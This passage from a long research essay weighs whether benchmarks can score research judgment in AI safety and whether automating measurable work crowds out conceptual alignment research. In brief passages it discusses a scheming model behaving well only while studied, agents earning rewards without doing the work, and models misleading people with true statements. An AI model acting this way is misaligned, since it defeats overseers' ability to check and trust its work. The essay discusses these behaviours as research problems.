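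The agents in the Princeton experiment had no such score. When one of them dropped a promising hypothesis after a weak test, it got no feedback that this was a mistake. Li and colleagues' agent did get scores, but only for ten versions of a benchmark. It could learn from them that its tasks were too easy, but not what would be worth measuring instead. People helped by specifying the problem, which Chen and colleagues had already done for their agents. Li and colleagues write that deciding which problems are meaningful is "a judgment we do not yet know how to delegate".

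### Continuing projects that people have finished

Bowkis and colleagues propose a test that would cover more of these decisions. Researchers would give an agent the records of a completed project up to some point, including code, intermediate documents and meeting notes. The agent would continue the project, and the researchers would compare its progress with what people had achieved. The project would have to be recent enough that its results weren't in the agent's training data. Researchers could choose from more projects if they used older models, whose training data stop earlier.

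Giving an agent a real project's records up to a decision point could test the kind of decision that went wrong in the Princeton experiment. Suppose a team's first experiment failed, and its notes show that the team suspected the dataset, built a better one and found the effect. An agent given the notes up to the failure could either question the dataset or give up on the idea. It would also have to deal with the project's half-finished code and conflicting opinions, which a 250-word proposal leaves out.

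Grading would be easiest where the project reached a result that others have since confirmed. An agent that took a different route to the same result could still get credit, which avoids the main weakness of matching its plans against a published paper. An agent that pursued a different result would be harder to grade, because nobody would know what the original team might have found by pursuing it. Finished projects are also a biased sample, because teams are less likely to document and publish projects they abandon. An agent that learned from finished projects could overestimate how often persistence succeeds, and so continue a project that it should stop.

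## Testing models on finding flawed arguments

Research judgment also includes finding flaws in arguments. This looks easier to benchmark than choosing research directions, because a designer can insert a mistake into a sound paper and check whether a model notices it. This method works better for some kinds of mistakes than for others.

Suppose a team trains a model to be more honest and reports that its rate of lying fell from 40 to 20 percent. The report could be wrong in several ways.

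| Flaw | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | The model lied in 30 of 120 tests, which is 25 percent | Redoing the sum |
| Uncontrolled confound | The second test used easier questions than the first | Repeating the comparison with the same questions |
| Conclusion wider than its evidence | The team tested one small model in one kind of situation and concludes that the method makes models honest | More tests, though people have to decide how many are enough |
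| Mistaken framing | The team counts false statements, but the model has learned to mislead people with true ones | An argument about what honesty is and why it matters here |

Benchmarks cover calculation errors well and confounds fairly well. They cover overreaching conclusions only in simple cases, and mistaken framing hardly at all.

### Errors in published papers

In 2025, models were bad at finding errors in real papers. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong et al., 2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark of 91 errors in 83 papers. SPOT includes only errors that the paper's own authors admitted, drawn from their notes on withdrawn preprints and from PubPeer, a website where readers criticise published work. OpenAI's o3, the best of ten models, found 21.1 percent of the errors, and only 6.1 percent of the problems it reported matched an error in the benchmark. SPOT contains 37 faulty equations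 or proofs and 27 duplicated images, but only two errors in how an experiment was set up.

*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports that a single model call now finds more than half of a subset of 29 of these errors, all in equations and proofs from maths and computer science papers. The paper compares this with o3's 21.1 percent, but that figure covers all of SPOT, including the duplicated images, none of which o3 found. On equations and proofs, o3 had already found 62.6 percent of the errors within four attempts. Models have probably improved since then, but by less than the comparison suggests.

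Models score higher on benchmarks with planted errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues put 357 errors into copies of 30 recent preprints, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning. The errors ranged from a flipped sign in a minor term to percentages that add up to more than 100. The best systems found 71 percent of the errors in astrophysics and 81 percent in machine learning. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 found 91 percent of the mathematical errors in the machine learning papers. Zubeldia and colleagues excluded missing controls and interpretive judgment because these are harder to quantify and generally lack a clear right answer.

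The systems also reviewed clean copies of the papers. Automated checks rejected 30 percent of the leading systems' mathematical objections in astrophysics and 67 percent in machine learning, compared with 3 percent of their general objections. The higher rejection rates don't necessarily mean that models are worse at mathematics, because a computer can show that an objection to an equation is false, while a complaint that a method and its results don't quite fit together is hard to refute.

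Omissions seem to be harder to find than mistakes in the text. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Models found his first set too easily, so he made the errors subtler, partly by deleting information. The best system, GPT-5.5, then found 71 of the 100, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, so a reader could no longer rule out that they had picked the results they liked. Confounds can also be hard to spot, because a paper rarely mentions what its authors forgot to hold constant.

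### Flawed experiments

Designers can score confounds too, although the labels are less certain. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) built 1,858 pairs of experiment proposals. For each pair, language models turned an experiment from a prominent machine learning paper into a proposal of about 1,000 words, then added one flaw to a copy, typically changing only 2 percent of the text. In about a fifth of the pairs, the flawed experiment changes something else along with the method it is testing, so nobody could tell which of the two caused the result. In others, the measurement no longer matches the claim. Automated checks removed pairs in which the edit made no real difference or its wording revealed it. Ebadian and colleagues also dropped pairs that a panel of models solved easily.

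A model sees each pair of proposals twice, in opposite orders, and has to pick the sounder one each time. Claude Opus 5 was right both times for 77.9 percent of the pairs, where guessing would give 25 percent. Reviewers don't normally have a corrected version to compare with, so Ebadian and colleagues also had models rate each proposal alone. Opus 5 rated the sound version higher in 68.8 percent of a sample of pairs, where guessing would give 50 percent.

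The models' explanations suggest that they often noticed the flaw but gave it too little weight. Some dismissed it as standard practice or repeated the flawed proposal's own justification for it. One model called the flawed proposal's exclusion of certain failures a red flag when it read the sound proposal first, but praised the same exclusion when it read the flawed proposal first. On a harder subset, two leading models did better when told that one proposal contained a flaw, and better still when told what kind. Models in TASTE likewise recognised novelty without giving it much weight. This could be a problem in automated research, where a reviewing agent will usually find a plausible justification for every choice in the proposal it reads.

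People with graduate training in machine learning checked 210 pairs, with one reviewer for each. From their verdicts, Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86 percent of the benchmark's pairs contain a real and consequential flaw. But reviewers accepted only 52 of the 79 pairs that three leading models all got wrong. When reviewers rejected a pair, they mostly agreed that the edit had changed the experiment, but not that it had made it clearly worse. Some of the models' apparent mistakes are therefore legitimate differences of opinion. As models improve, pairs with doubtful labels will account for more of their remaining errors, so a higher score will be weaker evidence that a model is better at finding flaws.

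### Conclusions that go too far

A designer can plant an overreaching conclusion in a paper by strengthening a sentence. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) gives the example of changing "performs comparably to prior methods" to "consistently surpasses all prior methods". A model can catch this by comparing the sentence with the results in the altered paper.

Most overreach in safety research is probably harder to catch. In the honesty example, nothing in the team's results contradicts the conclusion that the method makes models honest. To judge that the conclusion goes too far, a reviewer has to estimate how well the method would work on models and in situations nobody has tested, and experts may disagree about that.

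Even the simpler kind has been difficult for some systems. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a test on 115 papers, each with one altered finding, result or conclusion. The best system mentioned the error in 27 percent of its reviews, but it ran on a small open model, so the result is weak evidence about the best models available. In some of its failures, the system recorded the error in its notes but left it out of the review, which again looks like a problem of weighting.

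### Critiques of conceptual arguments

None of these benchmarks is designed to test for mistaken framing. The closest work is on conceptual questions, which have no known answer to check against. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, argue that people can often judge an argument about such a question without agreeing on the conclusion. For example, philosophers disagree about utilitarianism, roughly the view that people should do whatever produces the most well-being. They can still agree that an objection about infinite well-being is irrelevant to someone who defends the view only for finite cases.

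Each item in the dataset consists of a short position and a critique of it. Experts rate how central the critique's target is to the position, how successfully the critique attacks it, whether its claims are correct and how clear it is, then give an overall rating from 0 to 1. One position claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, which many philosophers think is impossible:

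1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything she believes is true.
3. So Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought", but that premise only reports what somebody believes. The three raters gave this critique between 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. A better critique is that the second premise, that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, is partly a moral claim if she has moral beliefs. The raters gave this critique at least 0.95. They could see that the first critique fails without deciding whether facts can ever imply a moral conclusion.

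*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger version, LMCA, with 1,461 arguments against 560 positions, some of them about AI risk. Epoch AI explains that a model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because experts don't fully agree, the designers estimate that even an excellent judge would score only about 85. LMCA makes up 60 percent of the index, and two tests with a ceiling of about 100 make up the rest, so the highest realistic index score is 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100 = 91. In August 2026, Opus 5 led with 73.6. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expected LMCA to start saturating in about a year.

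LMCA is good evidence against the strong version of premise 2, that benchmarks cannot readily score judgment. It tests a part of conceptual work on which experts agree fairly well, and models are getting better at it. But the labels rely heavily on Emery Cooper, who rated nearly every argument. Since there are only 2,140 ratings, more than half of the arguments have just one rater. To check agreement, four to six people independently rated about 50 arguments and then spent seven or eight hours discussing them. A model could still approach the ceiling by learning what a small group of researchers thinks, including any mistakes they share.

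A model might also do well by recognising a critique's style instead of assessing its argument. In the 2025 dataset, long critiques by the researchers were almost always strong, while those by language models were disproportionately weak. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a model trained on the expert ratings improved mostly at identifying weak critiques, many of them by language models. It kept its advantage when the critiques were reworded, so style can't explain the whole improvement.

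### Philosophical questions with correct answers

Some philosophical questions do have answers that anyone can check. DTBench, another part of the index, has 407 multiple-choice questions about situations like Newcomb's problem, each with a correct answer. In that problem, a player can take a closed box or both it and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Philosophers still disagree about what the player should do.

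What a particular theory recommends is a different matter. Evidential decision theory treats the player's choice as evidence about what the predictor did. If the predictor is right with probability *p*, the expected winnings in dollars are

one box: 1,000,000*p*

both boxes: 1,000,000(1 − *p*) + 1,000

According to the theory, the player should take one box whenever *p* is above 0.5005. People who reject the theory can still check the calculation.

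Anthropic's Fable 5 answered 98 percent of the DTBench questions correctly, compared with 40 percent for random guessing, according to Epoch AI. So models can reason almost perfectly about some philosophical problems that have definite answers. DTBench has another 130 questions about models' attitudes, such as whether to take one box in Newcomb's problem, which don't count toward the score because they have no objectively correct answers. Noticing a mistaken framing is closer to answering these unscored questions, because it means asking whether the chosen framework is the right one.

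ACCoRD, the third part of the index, can reveal an error even when nobody knows the answer. Suppose one copy of a model puts the chance that an AI system is conscious at 30 percent, and another copy puts the chance that the system is both conscious and able to suffer at 40 percent. At least one of these numbers must be wrong, because two things can't be more likely together than one of them alone. The index uses 567 such checks. A model that fails them is unreliable on those questions, but it could pass them all and still have false beliefs, as long as those beliefs were consistent.

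### Errors that nobody has noticed

To test whether models can find errors, a designer needs a list of known ones. These come from retractions and corrections, or the designer inserts them, so the list can't include an error that nobody has noticed. Son and colleagues kept only errors that the original authors had admitted, which makes the labels reliable but rules out any mistake that a whole field shares. A designer who plants errors doesn't need an admission but has to think of the errors first.

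Known errors are enough to measure recall, the share of known errors that a reviewer finds, but not precision, the share of reported errors that are real. Suppose a designer plants five errors in a safety paper and a model reports twelve problems, four of which match planted errors. Recall is 4/5, or 80 percent. Precision is 4/12, or 33 percent, if the other eight reports are all false alarms, and 100 percent if they are all real mistakes that were already in the paper. An expert has to check all eight to find out, and then check any new objections the next model raises. One of the eight could also be more important than any of the planted errors.

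Benchmark designers have handled this in different ways. Son and colleagues counted every unmatched report as false, because their case studies suggested that models very rarely found real errors missing from the list. o3's precision was therefore at least 6.1 percent. Zubeldia and colleagues set aside objections to clean papers that were open to interpretation, then relied mostly on language models to judge the rest. Setting those objections aside makes false alarms easier to count, but it removes many of the objections that take judgment to assess. *SciCoQA* (2026) describes an earlier project in which people checked a system's reports of inconsistencies in AI papers. The reports were fairly reliable, but the system missed many errors.

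Litvak didn't measure precision. In one setting, GPT-5.5 made 704 comments on his ten papers and found 66 of the planted errors. At ten minutes each, checking the remaining comments would take an expert more than 100 hours. The systems that found more planted errors also tended to make more comments, so a developer who trained a reviewer on recall alone might get one that flags everything.

Litvak also suggests a way to estimate how common each kind of error is in real papers. If systems catch only 10 percent of the planted errors of one kind, one could assume that real papers contain ten times as many errors of that kind as the systems report. He points out that this fails for errors that no system catches, because there are no reports to scale up.

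### Tasks that experts can judge and others cannot

Bowkis and colleagues propose a partial solution to the label problem, using tasks that an expert can judge easily but a non-expert can't. The expert's verdict serves as the correct answer. Non-experts then judge the same work, some alone and some with help, such as a debate between two AI systems. If the help brings their verdicts closer to the expert's, it has improved their judgment. Researchers could try this with the pairs from Tampered ML and reviewers who have never worked in machine learning. The expert could also rule on any new objections, which would let researchers measure precision but would take more of the expert's time.

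Developers would want to use the same kind of help on questions that experts can't settle, where experts would be in the position of the non-experts. In both cases people are judging something beyond their unaided ability, which is some reason to expect the results to carry over. Researchers could look for early signs of this by running the experiment with beginners, then students, then junior researchers. If the benefit stayed about the same as expertise increased, it would be more plausible that experts would benefit too.

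Experts and non-experts often go wrong for different reasons. A non-expert may miss a confound because they don't know a textbook fact, which a model that has learned from textbooks can supply. When a whole field is mistaken, the missing fact isn't in the textbooks, and a model that learned from them may repeat the mistake. Debate and similar methods break a hard question into easier ones and assume that a person can answer each correctly. Bowkis and colleagues expect some of the smaller questions in alignment research to remain matters of judgment on which experts disagree. The methods could still help if those questions were easier than the original one, but nobody knows how often they are.

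Training has a similar problem. Bowkis and colleagues describe a model that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will become good at designing new ones. If the existing tests don't reliably measure honesty, the model may learn to predict their results very well and still design tests with the same fault.

Questions that experts once disagreed about and later settled would be a closer match. Researchers could give people only the evidence available at the time and a model trained before the answer appeared, then see whether they reached the answer sooner than the field did. This test would still favour questions that new evidence eventually settled.

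## Whether benchmarks draw effort away from unmeasured work

Premise 3 is that developers first automate the tasks that benchmarks score, at the expense of other work. A benchmark could lead developers to automate some tasks first by making it easier to train AI systems on them, or by attracting people, money and computing power that would otherwise go to unscored work. Only the second draws resources away from work that depends on judgment.

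### Why scored tasks are easier to train on

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. With an automatic score, a developer can repeat this at enormous scale without asking a person to judge anything. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), turns this into a general rule, that the easier a task's results are to verify, the easier it is to train AI on the task. He expects AI to solve every solvable task that is easy to verify, and lists five conditions that make training easier:

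1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. A developer can check many solutions at once.
4. The check tracks the quality of the solution closely.
5. The check can rank solutions, instead of only passing or failing them.

Choosing between two research agendas meets hardly any of these conditions. Chen and colleagues worry about failures that are slow to appear, and fixes for those failures also fail the second condition because they take a long time to check. Wei's example of slow checking is a diet of bison and broccoli, which is quick to propose but would take years to test.

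As evidence, Wei notes that almost all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four conditions and that AI has solved most benchmarks so far. But he also says that a benchmark that failed those conditions would struggle to become popular. If so, there are few records of how quickly AI improves at tasks that are hard to verify, and little to compare the solved benchmarks with. The Conceptual Reasoning Index, which uses expert ratings, is one of the few exceptions, and scores on it have been rising. It is therefore reasonable to accept that verifiable tasks are easier to train on, but not that AI isn't improving at other tasks.

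People can also make a task easier to verify by preparing a way to check the results. Wei's examples are an answer key for a maths competition and a set of tests for a coding problem. Planting errors in research papers likewise makes peer review easier to verify. The tasks AI learns therefore depend partly on which tasks people spend time preparing in this way.

### Rewarding one task out of two

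Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give the standard economic account of what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. They start with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters thought teachers would work harder, while opponents thought they would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to concentrate on the basic skills tested.

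In the model, a worker divides effort between two tasks and cares only about the total. The employer can pay a fixed wage, or add a bonus for the measured task. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people are happy to do some work without a bonus, which most earlier models left out.

Their example is a contractor renovating a house. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not how much care the contractor takes, and a job done without any care is worth nothing.

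1. With a fixed wage, the contractor does as much work as they are happy to do. They don't mind how they divide it, so they follow the homeowner's wishes and put effort into both speed and care.
2. With a bonus for speed, an hour spent on speed earns extra money. An hour spent on care is just as tiring and earns nothing, so the contractor stops taking care.
3. The job is then worthless, however quickly it finishes.

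The best contract has no bonus at all, even if the homeowner can measure speed perfectly. This extreme result depends on the two kinds of effort being completely interchangeable. Holmstrom and Milgrom also have a more general formula, which for a perfectly measured task reduces to

best bonus = *B*ₘ − *d* × *B*ᵤ

Here *B*ₘ and *B*ᵤ are the values of one more unit of effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and *d* is the amount of unmeasured effort that the worker drops for each extra unit of measured effort. If *d* is positive, the employer should pay a smaller bonus than the measured task alone would justify. If the tasks help each other, *d* is negative and the bonus should be larger. Premise 3 is the claim that *d* is positive and fairly large in safety research.

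The "worker" here would be a company, research team or funder allocating its resources, and the "bonus" would be whatever a rising score brings, such as publications, grants or customers. Employers who know that a measure is incomplete often give it little weight. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite fast-food chains, where franchisees kept at least 90 percent of their sales revenue while managers of company-owned restaurants usually had no explicit bonus. A large bonus might have led those managers to neglect the long-term value of a restaurant they didn't own. An AI company could decide not to judge its safety teams by benchmark scores. The field as a whole can't do this as easily, because nobody sets the rewards for everyone in it.

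### What a shift in effort would cost

Suppose the value of a laboratory's safety research is the square root of its measured output times its unmeasured output. The laboratory has ten units of effort, and each unit produces one unit of output. An even split of effort gives a value of √(5 × 5) = 5. If a benchmark leads the laboratory to put nine units into measured work and one into unmeasured work, the value falls to √(9 × 1) = 3.

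The benchmark may also make measured work more productive, because agents can hill-climb on it. If each unit of measured effort produces *k* times as much, the uneven split gives √(9*k*), which exceeds 5 when *k* is above 25/9, or about 2.8. The *k* needed to reach 5 depends heavily on how far effort has moved.

| Measured and unmeasured effort | Value with no productivity gain | Gain needed to match the original 5 |
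|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 5.0 | None |
| 7 and 3 | 4.6 | 1.2 times |
| 8 and 2 | 4.0 | 1.6 times |
| 9 and 1 | 3.0 | 2.8 times |
| 9.5 and 0.5 | 2.2 | 5.3 times |
| 9.9 and 0.1 | 1.0 | 25 times |

A moderate shift does little harm, and even a fairly small productivity gain makes up for it. Leike hopes automation will multiply research output by ten or more, and a tenfold gain on measured work alone would make up for every split in the table except the last.

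But this compares the laboratory only with its own past. If it had kept the even split and still made measured work 2.8 times as productive, the value would have been about 8.3 instead of 5. The laboratory could therefore be doing better than before the benchmark existed and still be losing a lot by neglecting judgment. It takes much less evidence to show that benchmarks make safety research less useful than it could be than to show that they make it worse.

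The square root also reflects an assumption that each kind of work is nearly useless without the other. If the value were the sum of the two outputs, moving effort between them would not reduce it, and any productivity gain would be an improvement.

### Evidence that benchmarks steer development

AI companies care about benchmark scores. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) cites evidence that models with a higher leaderboard rank tend to have more commercial users. According to *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025), companies reportedly spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get top scores on tests such as ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard maths problems. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that OpenAI and the benchmark's makers agreed to keep the funding secret until OpenAI released its o3 model, and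 that OpenAI's agreement not to train on the problems was only verbal.

These examples show that a high score is worth money to a company. They are weaker evidence that the company would otherwise have trained its models to do something else. Without FrontierMath, OpenAI would probably still have wanted a model that is good at maths, and good models would attract users and score well even if customers never looked at a leaderboard.

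Two papers address academic research more directly. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) describes researchers returning to the same few datasets and optimising for them at the expense of wider usefulness. *The Trust Paradox* (2026) cites an argument that frequent benchmarking leads researchers to pursue small improvements over risky, long-term work. That argument is very close to premise 3, but the paper adds that there is still little empirical evidence of how computer scientists in different subfields use language model leaderboards from day to day.

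Scores have directly determined what some automated research agents learned. Gao and colleagues, for example, trained agents only on recordings that ended in a measurable improvement. This shows that Wei's mechanism already operates on research tasks, but not that anyone gave up work on judgment to do this training.

Alignment researchers may also have moved towards measurable work for reasons unrelated to benchmarks. *What just happened?* is a critical history of alignment work at AI companies by someone who joined OpenAI in 2021. Around 2018, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had several theoretical proposals for supervising AI systems more capable than people. They mostly developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its responses. In one OpenAI test, people preferred a model trained this way to one more than 100 times larger that had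 learned only from example responses.

The method was extremely useful for products, and according to the history, someone who only wanted more capable AI would have done much the same work. In its account, conceptual work lost ground because of money, prestige and researchers' wish to have a large impact. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers involved, disputes how much the method contributed to ChatGPT. If the history is right, though, removing benchmarks would have done little to help conceptual work, because the alternative would still have been useful and prestigious.

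### Where safety researchers work

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that technical AI safety had about 600 full-time-equivalent workers in 2025. The largest categories were the safety of language models, interpretability, and a mixed category that was mostly experimental. Agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it means for an intelligent system to have goals and make decisions, had a total of eight people at three active organisations, or 1.3 percent of the workforce. Adding four people at the Alignment Research Center, which the analysis lists under theoretical research, brings the share to 2 percent.

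Conference papers show a similar pattern. Of the 2,328 safety papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences since 2019, a language model classified 657 as interpretability, 27 as agent foundations and 8 as strategy and forecasting. These counts understate conceptual safety work, which often appears only on blogs and forums.

The headcount is partly guesswork, based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. One commenter suspected it was too low by 50 to 100 percent, and others questioned the small figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The headcount also groups people by topic, although research judgment is part of every topic, so an interpretability researcher who spends half the week deciding what to study counts entirely towards interpretability.

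A small share also doesn't show that anything drew researchers away. Agent foundations shrank most in 2024, when a change of strategy at one organisation more than halved the category. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had 10 of the category's 18 people, moved that year from the same analysis's list of technical organisations to its list of advocacy organisations.

Any effect of automation would probably take time to appear in such figures. *A genealogy of AI safety* traces 18 research directions through 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, and finds that money and research attention rarely move together and that one often lags the other by years. A headcount from 2025 couldn't show much about the effect of agents that became capable of this work in 2026.

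A better test would record how research teams divide their time and computing power before and after they receive agents that can hill-climb, and compare them with teams that receive the agents later. The teams that receive the agents first should spend fewer hours choosing questions and examining conclusions if premise 3 is right, and more if automation frees up researchers' time.

### Looking where the light is

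John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues that his field had moved to the wrong problems well before agents could automate any of its work. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), he compares most safety researchers to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there, even though he lost them in the park.

Wentworth's main explanation is selection. He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice works on how to get a model to report what it knows even if someone has tampered with the evidence people would use to check its report. After a few months, she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to another field. Bob works on AI debate and produces some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders continue to support him. Funders can easily see that Bob is making progress on something, but not whether it matters.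 As this repeats across the field, most researchers end up working on easy problems, whether or not those problems are important.

Effort can move away from unmeasured work even without a formal benchmark, because any visible progress can serve as a score. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, unmeasured work declines when people change how they divide their effort, but it can also decline without such a change if the people who do it leave.

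Wentworth also thinks that newcomers avoid the hardest problems when they don't see how to start, and that AI companies adopt whichever view of safety lets them keep racing. He would recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a physicist a few years past a doctorate, and let them form a largely separate community.

Wentworth's account of selection is plausible and doesn't require anyone to act foolishly. It is much weaker as evidence that the field is working on the wrong problems, because he largely assumes this and refers readers to other posts for the argument. He also accepts that, under his model, the easy problems could be the right ones.

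A later reviewer of the post objected that much of what Wentworth criticises is "correct prioritization by tractability". If two problems matter equally and one is ten times easier, it makes sense to start with the easier one. The reviewer also said Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of researchers in the MATS fellowship. A more sympathetic reviewer liked the account of how people avoid hard problems, but thought researchers with good taste could also do excellent work by following their curiosity.

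Leo Gao, another researcher, replied that most work in any field is poor, partly because of bad incentives, and that a few people make progress anyway. He compared alignment with capability research, where critics long dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching that avoided the real problem of understanding language, but scaling them up turned out to be major progress. Wentworth answered that his complaint was about which work becomes popular, not how much of it is poor. Gao pointed out that the most important capability papers weren't popular at first either.

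Gao's comparison is a good reason not to dismiss a line of research just because it avoids the hardest problem. It is less reassuring about how the field would discover a mistake, because capability researchers learned that scaling worked when they used the resulting models, and alignment researchers have no equally safe way to test their work.

### Why automation might leave more effort for judgment

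Even if visible progress has shaped the field so far, automation could reverse the trend by making experiments easier to run. MATS, which runs the fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. MATS Research's *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* reports that organisations mainly wanted people who could quickly run experiments on an existing research agenda. But most of the technical organisations expected people who create new agendas to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over routine experiments. This is the opposite of what premise 3 predicts about how people will spend their time.

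These are expectations drawn from a small number of interviews, and MATS hasn't formally checked how well its 2024 report held up. The interviews also suggest that automation could take up more of senior researchers' time. The field is short of senior researchers who can supervise others, and junior engineers often accept badly designed code from an AI system that experienced engineers would recognise as bad. Suppose a senior researcher has 20 hours a week for planning and reviewing, and needs an hour to check each result from an agent. Once agents produce 20 results a week, checking them leaves no time for planning. Automation frees senior researchers' time only if checking the agents' work takes less of it than supervising the earlier work did.

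Improvements in general ability could also help with both measured and unmeasured work. A model trained on maths and code may become better at assessing arguments, in which case progress on one task helps with the other and *d* in Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula could be negative. The evidence is mixed, since newer models score higher on conceptual reasoning but not reliably higher on TASTE.

Another objection is that AI companies would automate the same tasks without any public benchmark. Arb Research lists a Google DeepMind team that works on automated alignment research, and Anthropic's researchers picked or built the benchmarks for their own agents. Withholding a public benchmark therefore probably wouldn't protect unmeasured work. But the bias would remain, because a company that relies on private scores will also find it easiest to automate the tasks it can score.

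The most positive case for benchmarks is that current agents are very good at raising a score, so researchers should find metrics that are worth improving for as many alignment problems as possible. For example, a researcher could spend a few hours setting up a search for training tasks that make a model broadly misaligned, and an agent could then build and test far more tasks than a person would have time for. The result would be useful even if the agent found no such tasks.

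This case depends on where the extra effort comes from. In the earlier example, the laboratory moved four units of effort from judgment to the benchmark, and the value fell from 5 to 3. If it moved those four units from capability research instead, it would have nine units of measured safety work and five of judgment, and the value would rise to √(9 × 5), or about 6.7. Capability research already has many scores for agents to raise, so without alignment benchmarks, agents might spend more of their time on it.

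Holmstrom and Milgrom also show how an employer can reward measured work without causing workers to neglect the rest. If the tasks can be separated, one worker should do the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong rewards, and another should do the hardest to measure. Chen and colleagues divide labour between agents and people in a similar way. But Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that some tasks can't be separated, since a worker paid for quantity may always be able to hurry at the expense of quality. Pfau raised the same problem about the small decisions that agents make within an experiment. Even where the tasks can be separated, a company would have to reserve people and computing power for the unscored work, or the people responsible for it could end up spending their time on the agents' results.

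## Whether faster empirical work helps conceptual work

Premise 4 is that gains on checkable tasks do not carry over to judgment. Carlsmith agrees that conceptual alignment research is hard to evaluate, but he thinks automated experiments could make it easier. His argument requires only that agents' experiments show people when they can trust an AI system's philosophy, even if agents that run good experiments don't become good philosophers.

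### Carlsmith's two stages

In the first stage, developers automate empirical alignment research up to the level of the best human experts. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this stage because researchers have much more freedom to inspect and alter a model than neuroscientists have with a brain, and they can run experiments at computer speed. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to automate sciences such as biology, so they will probably work on many of the same evaluation problems anyway.

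In the second stage, the automated researchers study how to evaluate work that experiments can't test:

1. They test methods of scalable oversight, such as AI debate, that help people judge difficult work.
2. They study generalisation, meaning how a model trained on tasks that people can judge behaves on tasks that they can't.
3. They make models more transparent, for example by examining the computations inside a model or checking whether its written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer.

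Developers then use the results to train and check agents that do conceptual research.

The plan reduces the conceptual work that people must do unaided, but doesn't eliminate it. It looks circular, because people would have to build a system that does conceptual alignment research before they had done much of it themselves. Carlsmith replies that people wouldn't necessarily need to do much physics to build an AI system that can do physics. However, he accepts that somebody has to combine the experimental evidence to judge whether the agents are safe to rely on, and that this is partly conceptual work.

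### What the plan requires

The first stage requires a way to tell whether research agents have done good work. According to *Autonomous Research Agents*, verifying an agent's behaviour is often a bigger obstacle in training than the agent's raw ability. Developers who release a research agent typically publish the model and its training data, but not a version of the reward that others can rerun, so outsiders can't check whether the agent earned its reward by doing the work. Chen and colleagues' agents did well on failures that have good benchmarks, but the papers that reviewers rejected in the Princeton experiment were far from expert level.

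Research on oversight needs questions with known answers. Carlsmith suggests keeping recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then seeing whether physicists from other fields can reproduce them with the model's help. Researchers could also write subtly bad philosophical arguments, find people who miss the mistakes, and see whether an AI debate helps them notice the mistakes. For forecasting, they could build a simulated society and ask a model what will happen in it. In each case, developers would still have to assume that a method that works on these questions also works when nobody knows the answer.

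Research on generalisation relies on a similar assumption. If people can judge physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train a model on the first level and test it on the second. Success is some evidence that the model will also cope with the third. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested techniques of this kind and techniques that try to draw out what a model knows without human labels. Its datasets were built around three difficulties developers could realistically face. Combining techniques sometimes helped, but no technique or combination performed reliably well. This is evidence that the methods aren't ready yet, though Carlsmith argues that a huge amount of automated research could improve them.

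A scheming model could also behave well whenever researchers study how it generalises. Transparency matters most in this case, because developers with very good transparency tools could tell whether a model was trying its best even if they couldn't judge its answer. That would rule out sabotage but not honest mistakes, such as nineteenth-century physicists' belief in the aether.

The most serious difficulty may be that the second stage relies on fields that are themselves hard to automate. Carlsmith's plan needs scalable oversight, model organisms (models deliberately given a flaw so that researchers can study it) and the science of deep learning. Anthropic lists scalable oversight among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise, in contrast to the failures it chose for its agents. In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research,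 which tests models for scheming, expects many projects in all three fields to be harder to automate than a typical capability project. He thinks that scalable oversight mostly lacks new concepts and that the other two fields exist to produce insights.

Anthropic has nevertheless started on the second stage. It presents the weak-to-strong experiment as research on scalable oversight, though the agents worked only on a scored version of the problem.

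### How oversight could reach judgment tasks

Bowkis and colleagues see scalable oversight as one of two ways to train agents on tasks that people judge badly. In a debate, for example, an agent might claim that ten experiments show a new model to be honest. The debate then proceeds as follows:

1. One AI system defends the claim and another attacks it.
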